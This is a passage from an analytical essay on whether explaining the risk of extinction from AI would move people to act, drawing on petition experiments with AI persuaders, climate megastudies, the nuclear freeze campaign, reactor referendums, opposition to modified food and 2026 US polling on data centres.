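Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the conversations that changed minds most won the most signatures. In the first experiment, five AI models each followed three kinds of instructions, which made 15 versions of the conversation. The correlation between how much each version raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

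In both experiments, the versions that participants said taught them most also changed attitudes most, but did not win more signatures. In the second experiment, reported learning had a correlation of 0.85 with attitude change and −0.16 with signatures, almost the same as in the first.

One of the eight strategies gave people facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue. It was among the best at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the others. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to a pledge added 20.6. An AI that could use any mixture of the strategies did best, adding 23.7. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives changes in attitude but not in behaviour.

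### Is information really so weak?

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A correlation from 15 versions is very imprecise, and 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. With eight strategies, 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The second analysis does add some support, because the researchers had planned it in advance and it gave a similar answer.

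The signing figures also varied too little between strategies to show whether they were linked to attitudes, unless the link was strong. The best and worst strategies differed by 7.5 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance alone could spread eight equally good strategies over three or four points, so perhaps half of that range is noise. A statistical test suggests that the strategies did differ somewhat, but with this much noise, a weak or moderate link with attitudes would be hard to detect.

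More importantly, these correlations compare the persuasive conversations only with one another. A low correlation means that the versions that raised support more did not reliably raise signing more. It doesn't show that people signed without being persuaded of anything, since the conversations on average raised both support and signing compared with the control group.

The fact-based strategy still raised signing by 16.2 points, about four-fifths of the increase from the other strategies. But the AI using it was also trying to get people to sign, so the facts may have contributed most of that increase or almost none. To find out, the researchers would have needed one AI that explained the issue without mentioning signing, and another that asked for a signature without explaining anything. They can say with some confidence that an AI already pressing for a signature gains little by adding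 more facts.

Participants were also paid, and some may have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The control group would have felt less of this pressure, since nobody had spent seven minutes urging them to sign.

### Winning people over and getting supporters to act

Hackenburg and colleagues also split participants by their earlier opinion of the petition. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported it, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. The researchers relate this to political scientists' distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. They tested whether supporters' attitudes had changed little only because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

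If the pattern is real, it helps explain the low correlations. Suppose 50 of 100 people already support a petition. One conversation wins over 10 of the other 50 and gets 10 existing supporters to sign. A second conversation also gets 10 existing supporters to sign but wins over nobody. The first is far better at changing minds, but a count of signatures on the day would show no difference.

The difference could appear later. If someone asks all the supporters to sign another petition a month later and one in five agrees, the first conversation leads to 12 new signatures and the second to 10. Information may therefore produce action slowly, by increasing the number of people who might act when asked later. Experiments that measure signing straight after a conversation can't detect this. But it would happen only if people stayed persuaded, and the next experiment gives some reason to doubt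 that.

### A politician's warning about AI and jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied AI and jobs, not extinction. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, when AI was a much smaller political issue than it is now.

People evidently need little technical knowledge to support policy on AI. In the control group, only 24% correctly said that systems such as ChatGPT predict patterns, even though the right answer earned a small reward. Guessing at random among the three answers would have produced about 33%. Yet 64% of the group wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, so at least 40% wanted intervention without knowing this basic fact.

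The other respondents read a short speech by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Respondents had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, a basic check of understanding. Afterwards they could say whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches.

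| Speech | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech, the closest of the three to a campaigner's warning, clearly increased demand for government action but had no clear effect on people's willingness to act themselves. Allowing for chance, the true effect on willingness probably lies between a fall of about 2 points and a rise of about 3. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but only the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced it.

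The optimistic speech mainly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, which makes sense if it reassured them. The balanced speech is more puzzling, because it increased demand for intervention but reduced willingness to sign. Readers may have seen less need to act because the politician had promised to deal with the problem. All three speeches contained such a promise, and none asked readers to do anything. A warning that ended with a request might have led more people to act.

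Understanding the speech better does not seem to have made people more willing to sign. When Battiston and colleagues kept only respondents who made fewer than three mistakes on questions about the speech, the pessimistic speech increased demand for intervention by 8.9 points, but willingness to sign was 1.6 points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the control group had no speech to answer questions about, so it kept its careless members. Still, the result does not support the idea that warnings fail to mobilise people because they haven't understood them.

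People over 65 were an exception. The pessimistic speech raised their willingness to sign by 6.7 points, and their support for the pessimistic petition by even more. Most of them have no job to lose, so they were probably worried about other people's. The researchers looked at many groups, so some differences will be due to chance, but this one is larger than chance would usually produce. It also fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which people aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to messages about jobs.

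When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the speeches no longer had a detectable effect on demand for intervention. A single speech may have been too weak to have a lasting effect, and Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may also have changed people's views. But if a campaign's effect on opinion fades within two months, it will leave few new supporters to mobilise later.

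### Between saying yes and signing

Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did, so roughly one in fifteen of those who said they would sign followed through. In the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles, by contrast, about 70% of those who intended to sign a petition did so.

Much of this difference probably comes from how easy it was to sign. Battiston and colleagues wanted to show the Change.org link as soon as people said they were willing to sign, but the polling company did not allow it, so the link appeared on the last screen, after more questions, when many people must have wanted to finish. Hackenburg and colleagues put the petition in a pop-up inside the survey and got far more signatures. The Dutch respondents were also living through a national campaign.

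The gap between what people said they would do and what they did also differed between petitions. In the control group, 17% said they would sign the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Of the 320 people who signed, 36% chose the pessimistic petition, 52% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The pessimistic petition had at least as much stated support as the balanced one but received about a third fewer signatures. So campaigners who rely on stated intentions can overestimate how much people will do and misjudge which appeal works best.

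The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so they know how the warning affected people's stated willingness, but not whether it changed how many people signed.

Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. To collect them, a campaign would have to show the petition to every American and hold their attention for the length of a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all is a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique. If so, an experiment with paid participants leaves out the hardest step.

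### Writing to a representative about the climate

Climate researchers have tested many more messages. The largest American trial of this kind, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 short interventions, nearly all from an open call to researchers and practitioners. Each of the 31,324 participants went through one intervention or, in the control group, watched a video about tying knots. They could then make various promises, write to their political representative and divide $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation.

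Even in the control group, 65% of participants committed to attending a climate march. In the European surveys that Klandermans cites, only 6–7% of people had attended any lawful demonstration in the previous year. The countries and years differ, but most of the 65% can't have had a particular march in mind.

The letters are better evidence because the researchers forwarded them to real representatives. But they were easy to write, since participants didn't need to find an address and one clear sentence was enough. A letter counted even if it dismissed climate change. In the control group, 41% wrote something.

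Goldwert and colleagues combined letters, petitions and promises into an overall score for political advocacy. The most effective intervention raised this score by 6 points by describing successful climate campaigns and the happiness and friendships that come from taking part. Follow-up tests suggest that it worked largely by strengthening people's sense of efficacy. Goldwert and Vlasceanu give separate results in the supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, and these look different. The table shows eight of the 17 interventions, with letter rates converted from their estimates.

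| Intervention | Willingness to join a campaign (0–100) | Wrote a letter | Average donation from $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 47 | 41% | $4.80 |
| Success and friendship in climate campaigns | 56 | 43% | $5.50 |
| America's nature as pure and sacred | 55 | 43% | $5.50 |
| Writing to a child about the future | 54 | 37% | $5.30 |
| Taking the perspective of activists | 52 | 38% | $5.40 |
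| Climate change as a threat to health | 52 | 38% | $5.10 |
| Danger, injustice and possible solutions | 51 | 46% | $5.30 |
| Protecting nature as patriotic | 50 | 47% | $5.20 |
| Explaining three climate policies | 50 | 38% | $4.70 |

Of the 17 interventions, 14 clearly raised people's stated willingness to join a campaign. Only three clearly raised letter writing: the patriotic message, the message about danger and injustice, and a set of stories meant to arouse hope and anger. Another three lowered it, including the letter to a child and the activists' perspective. These tests are not corrected for the number of comparisons, but there were six such results among the 17 interventions, and chance would produce about one.

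The correlation between an intervention's effect on willingness to campaign and its effect on letter writing is about 0.02, calculated from the rounded estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar correlation for attitudes and signing, with a different subject, country and type of message. The two estimates are about equally imprecise.

For donations, however, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.6, so stated willingness may predict some kinds of action but not others. The donation was more like a promise than it looks, because the researchers carried out the choices of only 100 people. A participant who gave away all $10 therefore gave up about 3 cents on average. Writing a letter was free but took more effort than moving money on a screen.

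Tiredness may explain part of the difference. Participants wrote about themselves in both the letter to a child and the activists' perspective, and some may not have wanted to write again. But the message about danger and injustice also included some writing, and it increased letters to representatives. Two of the three messages that increased letter writing drew attention to unfairness or to harm done by powerful people, which fits the finding that a sense of injustice leads people to join collective action. A message about Americans' shared guilt reduced letter writing. Warnings about AI might therefore prompt more action if they blame particular companies rather than humanity, though three messages are too few to establish that.

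Eight interventions raised the overall political advocacy score among Democrats, but none did among Republicans. The researchers contacted everyone again after two weeks and found no lasting effects, but only a quarter replied, which was too few to tell whether the effects had faded.

An earlier trial used a more demanding task. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6%, and arousing negative emotions increased people's intention to share information by 12.1%. But no intervention increased the effort people put into a tree-planting task, and several reduced it.

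Those reductions may mean that participants had run out of patience, or that reflecting on the climate made them feel they had done their part. Planting trees is also not political action, so someone who has just learned that governments must act might reasonably see less point in it. Still, the writing exercise that raised policy support most in this trial reduced the number of letters to representatives in the American trial. A campaign that chose the exercise for its effect on policy support could have ended up with fewer letters than if it had done nothing.

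### Explaining the danger or explaining the remedy

An information campaign can explain why something is dangerous or what a government could do about it. The intervention on climate policies did the second, using a video from earlier research by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues on attitudes to climate policy. The video explained a ban on new combustion-engine cars, a carbon tax whose revenue is paid back to citizens in cash, and a green infrastructure programme.

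According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu, the video had earlier raised support for the tax with cash payments by 0.33 standard deviations among Americans and by 0.39 across 20 countries. An effect of 0.33 would leave about 63 in 100 viewers more favourable than the typical person who had not seen the video. The video also corrected the mistaken belief that such a tax must hurt people on low and middle incomes. So people can oppose a measure because they misunderstand it, whatever they think of the danger.

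In the American trial, the same video had little effect on what people did. Willingness to join a campaign rose by 3 points, donations didn't rise, and slightly fewer people wrote letters (38% compared with 41%, a difference that could be chance). The message about health, which explained the danger, raised willingness by 5 points and donations by about 30 cents. Letter-writing fell by the same small amount, which again could be chance. Explaining the danger may have motivated people slightly more than explaining the remedy, but neither led more people to write letters.

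Campaigners on AI may need to explain both. Few voters know what a licensing system for advanced AI or an international limit on training would involve, and a clear explanation might well win support for one. The climate results suggest that this support alone would not lead many people to write to their representatives.

### The missing trial on extinction

None of these trials shows how the argument about extinction affects action that takes significant time, money or effort. Hoes and Gilardi came closest. They randomly assigned people to read about existential risk from AI and measured petition signing, but their article is mostly about how readers judged the risks.

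The nearest substitute for a petition about AI risk is "Stop the risk of nuclear war", one of the eight petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment. It also concerned a catastrophe that no participant had lived through, and the effects on signing were fairly consistent across the eight petitions. The scale of the danger evidently doesn't stop people from signing a petition when someone argues for it and asks them to. But everyone already knows that nuclear weapons exist and can destroy cities. Someone hearing about extinction from AI has to accept several unfamiliar steps in the argument before a petition about it makes sense, so the explanation might matter more.

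A better trial would separate the argument from the request. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive the argument about extinction, a request to sign a petition for limits on AI, both, or neither, then give everyone the same chance to sign. If understanding leads to action, the argument should increase signatures even when nobody asks for them. If people act mainly because someone asks, the request should account for most of the increase, and adding the argument should change little.

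With about 3,000 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 23% signing. That is 12,000 people in total, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. The researchers could also score how well each person restates the argument, and some months later ask everyone to do something harder, such as attend a local meeting. If the argument works slowly, by creating supporters who can be persuaded to act later, the people who heard it should be more likely to attend.

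## What people did about nuclear war, nuclear power and modified food

Without such a trial, the best guide to how people respond to a risk of mass death is how they responded to earlier ones, and nuclear war is the closest case. By the early 1980s most Americans expected to die if there was a nuclear war, so campaigners had little left to explain about the danger.

### A danger that most people already understood

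The social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), and covered the same material in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske writes that people in effect gave themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

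They also knew what they wanted done, and 77% supported a mutual freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals. But they seldom worried about the danger, and Fiske writes that "Most people do nothing." Most people did not write to their representatives, join or give money to campaign groups, or sign petitions.

Fiske warns against calling this inaction irrational. Most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and if they are right that their efforts would change nothing, they may as well get on with their lives. This defence is weaker for people who care about strangers, as the earlier example of a year's campaigning showed.

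The few who did act differed from everyone else mainly in two ways. They thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, in concrete images such as burning buildings and screaming people. They also believed that citizens working together could prevent it, and they usually had friends or family who supported their activism. Their opinions about nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than average. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that they could live through one. Both groups tended to think war fairly likely, so their beliefs about what they could achieve explain their different choices better than their estimates of the danger.

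These comparisons don't show whether the vivid images and the confidence led to the activism or came from it. The evidence is also limited. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 articles on the subject published between 1987 and January 2024. Only nine of them studied activists, and only 57 used samples that represented the general population.

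The importance people gave the danger changed quickly. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country* collects answers to Gallup's question on the subject. People could give more than one answer.

| Gallup poll | War, nuclear war or international tensions | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 3% | 61% |
| October 1983 | 14% | 41% |
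| February 1984 | 11% | 29% |
| January 1985 | 27% | 20% |
| April 1987 | 23% | 13% |
| September 1988 | 5% | 9% |

Part of the rise after 1982 probably came from the economic recovery, which left people free to name something other than the economy. In a second series of polls, the share naming unemployment likewise fell from 46% to 24%, while the share naming nuclear war rose from 17% to 26%. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* quotes the man who presented those results as joking that worrying about being vaporised depends on having a full stomach. Arms talks were also back in the news by January 1985. People already knew what nuclear weapons could do before the rise, and they still knew in September 1988.

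In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes how Americans had lost interest in nuclear weapons earlier, between 1963 and 1980. The weapons grew in number and power over those years, but a 1963 treaty had moved American and Soviet tests underground, where they no longer spread fallout or produced pictures for newspapers.

### A film that 100 million people watched

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, puts the audience at about 100 million. Few explanations of a danger have reached so many people at once. ABC had announced the date in advance, so researchers could question people before the broadcast.

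Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* was broadcast, on the same evening. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Dozens of other teams ran smaller studies, many with students.

Fiske reports that after the film, people were more pessimistic about food, medical care, shelters and their own chances of survival. They also thought about nuclear war more, though this wore off within several weeks. But repeated studies found no change in what they thought the government should do about nuclear weapons. One reason is that most people already supported a mutual freeze. The film also did not discuss policy, so it gave viewers no reason to prefer one policy to another.

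It also did not set off widespread protest. The White House, Congress and the newspapers received no flood of letters or calls. People did call a toll-free number that an antinuclear campaign advertised on television, and they contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mostly to ask for information.

Schofield and Pavelchak found that after the broadcast, people were more likely to say they would act against nuclear war but felt less able to make a difference. A frightening talk about AI might have the same two effects. However, other studies that Fiske reviewed found no change in how able people felt to make a difference, so that effect may not be general.

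None of these studies can isolate the film's effect. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured also appeared among people who had not watched it, probably because the argument over the broadcast was widely covered in the news. Comparing viewers with non-viewers is therefore likely to understate the combined effect of the film and the news coverage. The comparison may also mislead because viewers chose to watch. In one study in *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a doctoral thesis, people who felt they had some control over political events were more likely to watch, and watching had no detectable effect.

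President Reagan saw the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He and antinuclear campaigners both understood the film, but they drew different lessons from it. Reagan concluded that the United States needed a strong deterrent to make sure such a war never happened, while the campaigners concluded that the country should stop building weapons.

### The campaign for a nuclear freeze

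The largest American campaign against nuclear weapons had already peaked by the time ABC showed its film. The campaign began in 1980, when the arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could support this demand without knowing about missile types, and it was hard to dismiss as surrender because it applied to both countries.

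The campaign grew from local votes. In November 1980 organisers in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts, and it won, including in most of the towns that voted for Reagan that day. In March 1982 about 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it. On 12 June that year a rally in New York drew as many as a million people. Local groups could win small victories, such as a town meeting's vote, and use them to persuade the next town.

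In September 1982 Wisconsin's voters backed the freeze, and in November it was on the ballot in nine more states and many cities and counties. It won in all nine states except Arizona and took about 60% of the votes cast across the country. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), broadcast less than a week before the November vote, includes a campaign advertisement for California's measure, Proposition 12, which passed with 52%. The advertisement responded to the worry about trusting the Russians by saying that the two countries' leaders should sit down and find a way to stop. In the same programme Reagan says that people who want to weaken America are manipulating the movement's many honest supporters.

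These results are surprising given the Gallup poll taken a few weeks earlier, in which only 3% of Americans named war or international tensions as a leading problem, while 61% named unemployment. But in a referendum, people who came to vote on something else also give their opinion on a question they may seldom think about. The freeze could therefore win even if it wasn't on the minds of most people who voted for it, as long as a smaller number cared enough to collect the signatures.

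The votes were only advisory, and turning them into policy was harder. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate blocked it that autumn. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze. Reagan beat him in 49 states, including every state whose voters had backed the freeze two years before. Voters who wanted a freeze had other reasons to choose Reagan, since the economy was recovering, he was popular, and early that year he had begun to speak of his own wish for a world without nuclear weapons. The result is therefore strong evidence that few of them let the freeze decide their vote, though it only weakly suggests that they had changed their minds about it.

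Three years later Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-based missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, argues that public pressure in America and Europe pushed Reagan's government into negotiations it would otherwise have avoided. Paul Lettow credits Reagan himself, and argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before he became president. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, or to the American arms build-up that the movement opposed.

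These accounts partly overlap, since a president who disliked nuclear weapons may have found it easier to negotiate when the public wanted him to. But the treaty came after the marches had shrunk, and the negotiations between Reagan and Gorbachev are a single case. Historians have found some evidence in the archives that officials worried about the movement, but they cannot observe what the same officials would have done without it.

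### Reactor accidents and the votes that followed

Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, but nuclear power has had accidents that people around the world followed, and several countries voted on it soon afterwards.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 had its largest electoral effect in Sweden. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, had resisted demands for a referendum on nuclear power. They changed their position within days of the accident, and Sweden voted a year later. All three options on the ballot promised to give up nuclear power eventually. One proposed to close the six working reactors within ten years, and 38.7% chose it. A majority of 58% chose the other two, which would first let Sweden complete its programme and go from six to twelve reactors. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing them all, but the first reactor closed only in 1999 and six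 still run today.

Opponents of nuclear power did no better in Maine, where they forced a vote in September 1980 on closing the state's only reactor. About 59% voted to keep it open, despite a recent accident at another American reactor.

Italy held a referendum a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Italian referendums can only strike out parts of existing laws, so nobody could vote directly on closing reactors. Three questions concerned nuclear power, such as whether the national government could impose a power station on an unwilling town, and between 72% and 81% of voters took the antinuclear side on each. Two other questions dealt with the courts and the prosecution of ministers, so some people came to vote on those. The government still treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990.

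The German state of Lower Saxony held an election much sooner after Chernobyl, in June 1986, while people were still worrying about fallout in milk and vegetables. The Greens, who had campaigned against reactors for years, rose only from 6.5% to 7.1% of the vote, and the conservative government stayed in power. The Social Democrats gained more than 5 points, and some voters who feared reactors may have turned to them. But unemployment and ordinary dissatisfaction with the government could also explain that gain.

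The Fukushima accident seems to have had a larger effect. It began on 11 March 2011, and the German state of Baden-Württemberg voted sixteen days later. The Greens' share of the vote rose from 11.7% to 24.2%. Conservatives had led the state for nearly six decades, but after the election it got Germany's first Green premier.

The accident accounts for only part of the gain. The Greens had led protests against a costly new railway station in Stuttgart, and polls taken shortly before the accident already put them at roughly 20%. Judging by those polls, Fukushima added about 4 points, though polls are imprecise and other things happened in the last weeks of the campaign. In Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted on the same day and had no station dispute, the Greens rose from 4.6% to 15.4%. This suggests that much of the gain in both states had a national cause, which could be the accident or the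 party's growing popularity over the previous year.

A small effect on the vote was enough to change the government in Baden-Württemberg, where the Greens and Social Democrats won 47.3% and the governing parties 44.3%. If the accident brought the Greens 4 points, half from the Social Democrats and half from the governing parties, then without it the government would have led by 46.3% to 45.3% and might well have survived.

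Surveys give better evidence of the accident's effect on opinion. Jan Goebel, Christian Krekel and colleagues used a panel survey of German households that was under way when the accident happened. It was largely chance whether people were interviewed before or after the accident, and those interviewed after it were more worried about the environment.

People in Britain and France saw the same pictures, but their governments went on supporting nuclear power. Unlike them, Germany had a movement that had fought reactors since the 1970s and a party that opponents of nuclear power could vote for. Chancellor Merkel had extended the lives of German reactors only months before, but she ordered the oldest ones to shut down within days of the accident, before either state had voted. She may have changed her mind about the risk, as she said, or feared the elections. Either way, the accident in Japan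 changed policy most where people had already organised around the issue.

### Modified food, where the strongest opponents knew least

Opponents of genetically modified food won major political victories with little help from public understanding, which is hard for the information view to explain. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked people how well they understood modified food and then tested them on basic science, with statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA". The participants were more than 2,000 American and European adults, according to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019).

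The more strongly people opposed modified food, the better they thought they understood it and the lower they scored when tested. Moderate opponents who thought they knew more usually did, but among the most extreme opponents, those who thought they knew more tended to know less. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* reports similar results in the United States, France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change, so we can't say in advance whether the same would be true of AI. The result is still a reason to be cautious about relying on people's own ratings of their familiarity, as the survey at Soares's Harvard talk did.

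In *Are GM food opponents stupid?* (2019), Claire Robinson of GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified crops, asks whether the evidence is sound. The quiz does leave out much of what the dispute is about. A farmer may have good reasons to object to seed patents without knowing which living things have DNA. But people who believed modified food was dangerous to eat were making a scientific claim, and a 2016 review by the American National Academies found no good evidence for it.

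The opposition still shaped policy. When American modified soya reached Europe in 1996, the British government had just admitted that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was probably killing people, after years of saying that beef was safe. Shoppers had reason to doubt official reassurance about food, whatever they knew about genes. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and others asked supermarkets to stop selling modified ingredients, and by 1999 the big British chains were removing them from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004. In 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters chose to ban farmers from growing modified crops for five years, and parliament has extended the ban several times since.

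Avoiding modified food took almost no effort, since shoppers could pick a different packet, and supermarkets risked losing customers if they ignored even a worried minority. Someone worried about extinction from AI can refuse to use a chatbot, but this does far less to stop a company whose largest customers are businesses. Americans, meanwhile, went on eating modified food with much less protest, though they were hardly better informed about genetics. In 2012 Californians rejected a measure that would only have required labels on it, by about 51% to 49%, after food and seed companies spent heavily against it.

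It is also unclear whether the people who knew least were the ones who acted. Fernbach and colleagues measured participants' opinions but did not check whether they had joined a campaign. The organisers who persuaded supermarkets may have known a lot about genetics and retailing, while drawing on the fears of shoppers who knew little about either.

### What the campaigns had in common

| Case | What drew attention | What campaigners asked for | What voters or shoppers could decide | Outcome |
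|---|---|---|---|---|
| American freeze, 1982 | Arms race and tension with Moscow | A halt by both superpowers | Advisory state and local votes | Won nearly everywhere, but no freeze followed |
| Sweden, 1980 | Three Mile Island | Closure within ten years | A national choice of three plans | Voters preferred a slower plan |
| Maine, 1980 | Three Mile Island | Closure of one reactor | A state referendum | Lost |
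| Italy, 1987 | Chernobyl | An end to nuclear power | Repeal of three legal provisions | Won, and the reactors closed |
| Baden-Württemberg, 2011 | Fukushima | An end to nuclear power | A state election | A Green-led government |
| Modified food in Europe, from 1996 | American soya, after "mad cow disease" | Removal from shops and fields | Purchases, and a Swiss referendum | Shops and governments restricted it |

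Each campaign had a specific demand, a decision that ordinary people could make, and groups already working on the issue. Most also followed an event that people could see, though the freeze did not depend on an accident. The public did not have to learn a long argument first in any of these cases. Most people already knew that bombs and reactors could kill, and shoppers only had to be suspicious of a new food.

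Maine shows that these conditions are not sufficient. They may not even make success more likely, because most of these cases are famous for having achieved something, and failed campaigns may have met the same conditions just as often. Suppose that 80 of 100 campaigns had a specific demand, and that 10 campaigns succeeded, including 8 with a specific demand. Anyone who studied only the successes would find a specific demand in 80% of them and think it important, even though 10% of campaigns succeeded with or without one.

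Researchers could do better by listing every election and referendum held since the 1970s in countries with nuclear reactors, and comparing those held soon after an accident with the rest. The comparison would still leave a lot of uncertainty, because there have been only three famous accidents. But it would include elections like Lower Saxony's, in which voters had just seen a disaster and mostly voted on other issues.

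## Has concern about AI reached the ballot?

Until 2026 there was little sign that AI affected how Americans voted, although many worried about it. In the main 2024 exit poll, voters chose their most important issue from democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy, so nobody could have chosen AI. Even in the early summer of 2026, few voters in Jain's poll ranked AI among their main issues.

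Americans had more chances to vote on AI in the elections of 3 November 2026. Towns in ten states held votes on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Two networks of campaign groups, funded by rival parts of the AI industry, together spent more than $100 million. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and many had campaigned against data centres or technology companies.

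### How many people voted on AI

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CNN reported the same figures for "AI and data centers", but the combined share was about 90% each for corruption and the cost of living. Voters could give one of these two answers for several issues, and on average they did so for more than two of these three.

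| Voters' answer | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% | NBC News exit poll |
| Limiting data centre construction is very important or the most important issue | 42% | Reuters/Ipsos, just before the election |
| AI is one of their two most important issues | 6% | Jain, May–June |
| AI was what drove their vote | 1% | Cygnal, after the election |

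AI ranks much lower when people have to pick one top issue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as the top issue for their vote, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves at most 13% for AI and everything else combined. In the exit poll that CBS News (2026) reported, voters who had to pick one issue put the economy first and democracy second. The 1% figure comes from Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as calling AI "literally the bottom option".

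Asking voters to pick a single issue, by contrast, undercounts those for whom AI mattered, because a voter who blames a data centre for her electricity bill may well answer "cost of living". The true share is probably between 1% and 56%, a range too wide to be of much use.

None of these figures measures how many people voted because of concern about extinction. The exit poll question combined AI with data centres, so voters worried about their well water would have given the same answer as voters worried about extinction.

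Some campaigners had hoped for more after a Quinnipiac poll in September. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* reports that nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI. But the question was hypothetical and didn't specify the candidate's party, opponent or other positions. A Republican can truthfully say that supporting guardrails makes a candidate more attractive and still never vote for a Democrat who supports them.

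### Party and issue together

Survey researchers writing in The Conversation (2026) argue that data centres helped the Democrats. In their August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community (76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans). Of those opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican.

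Most of this gap would exist even if nobody had based their vote on data centres, because Democrats are more likely to oppose them. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) reports that Democratic candidates won 98% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 6% of Republicans. If opponents of data centres had voted like everyone else in their party, they would have split about 60% to 39% for the Democrats. By this rough calculation from two different samples, party affiliation accounts for about two-thirds of the gap.

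After the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, opponents of data centres were still more likely to favour Democrats. The issue may have won votes, or people who had already decided to vote Democratic, perhaps out of anger at President Trump, may have adopted their candidate's view of data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports on an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power, which gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. The same doubt applies to this result, because people tend to prefer the party they like on most issues.

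Republican voters are a better test, because their party's leader loudly supported data centres. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 55% of Republicans opposed having one in their community. In November, 93% of Republicans voted for their party's House candidate. Even if the other 7% all opposed data centres, 48 of every 55 Republican opponents still voted for their party. Some of them didn't have to choose between their party and their opposition to data centres, because some Republicans had turned against unrestricted construction before the election, including Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who still lost.

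### What people had against data centres

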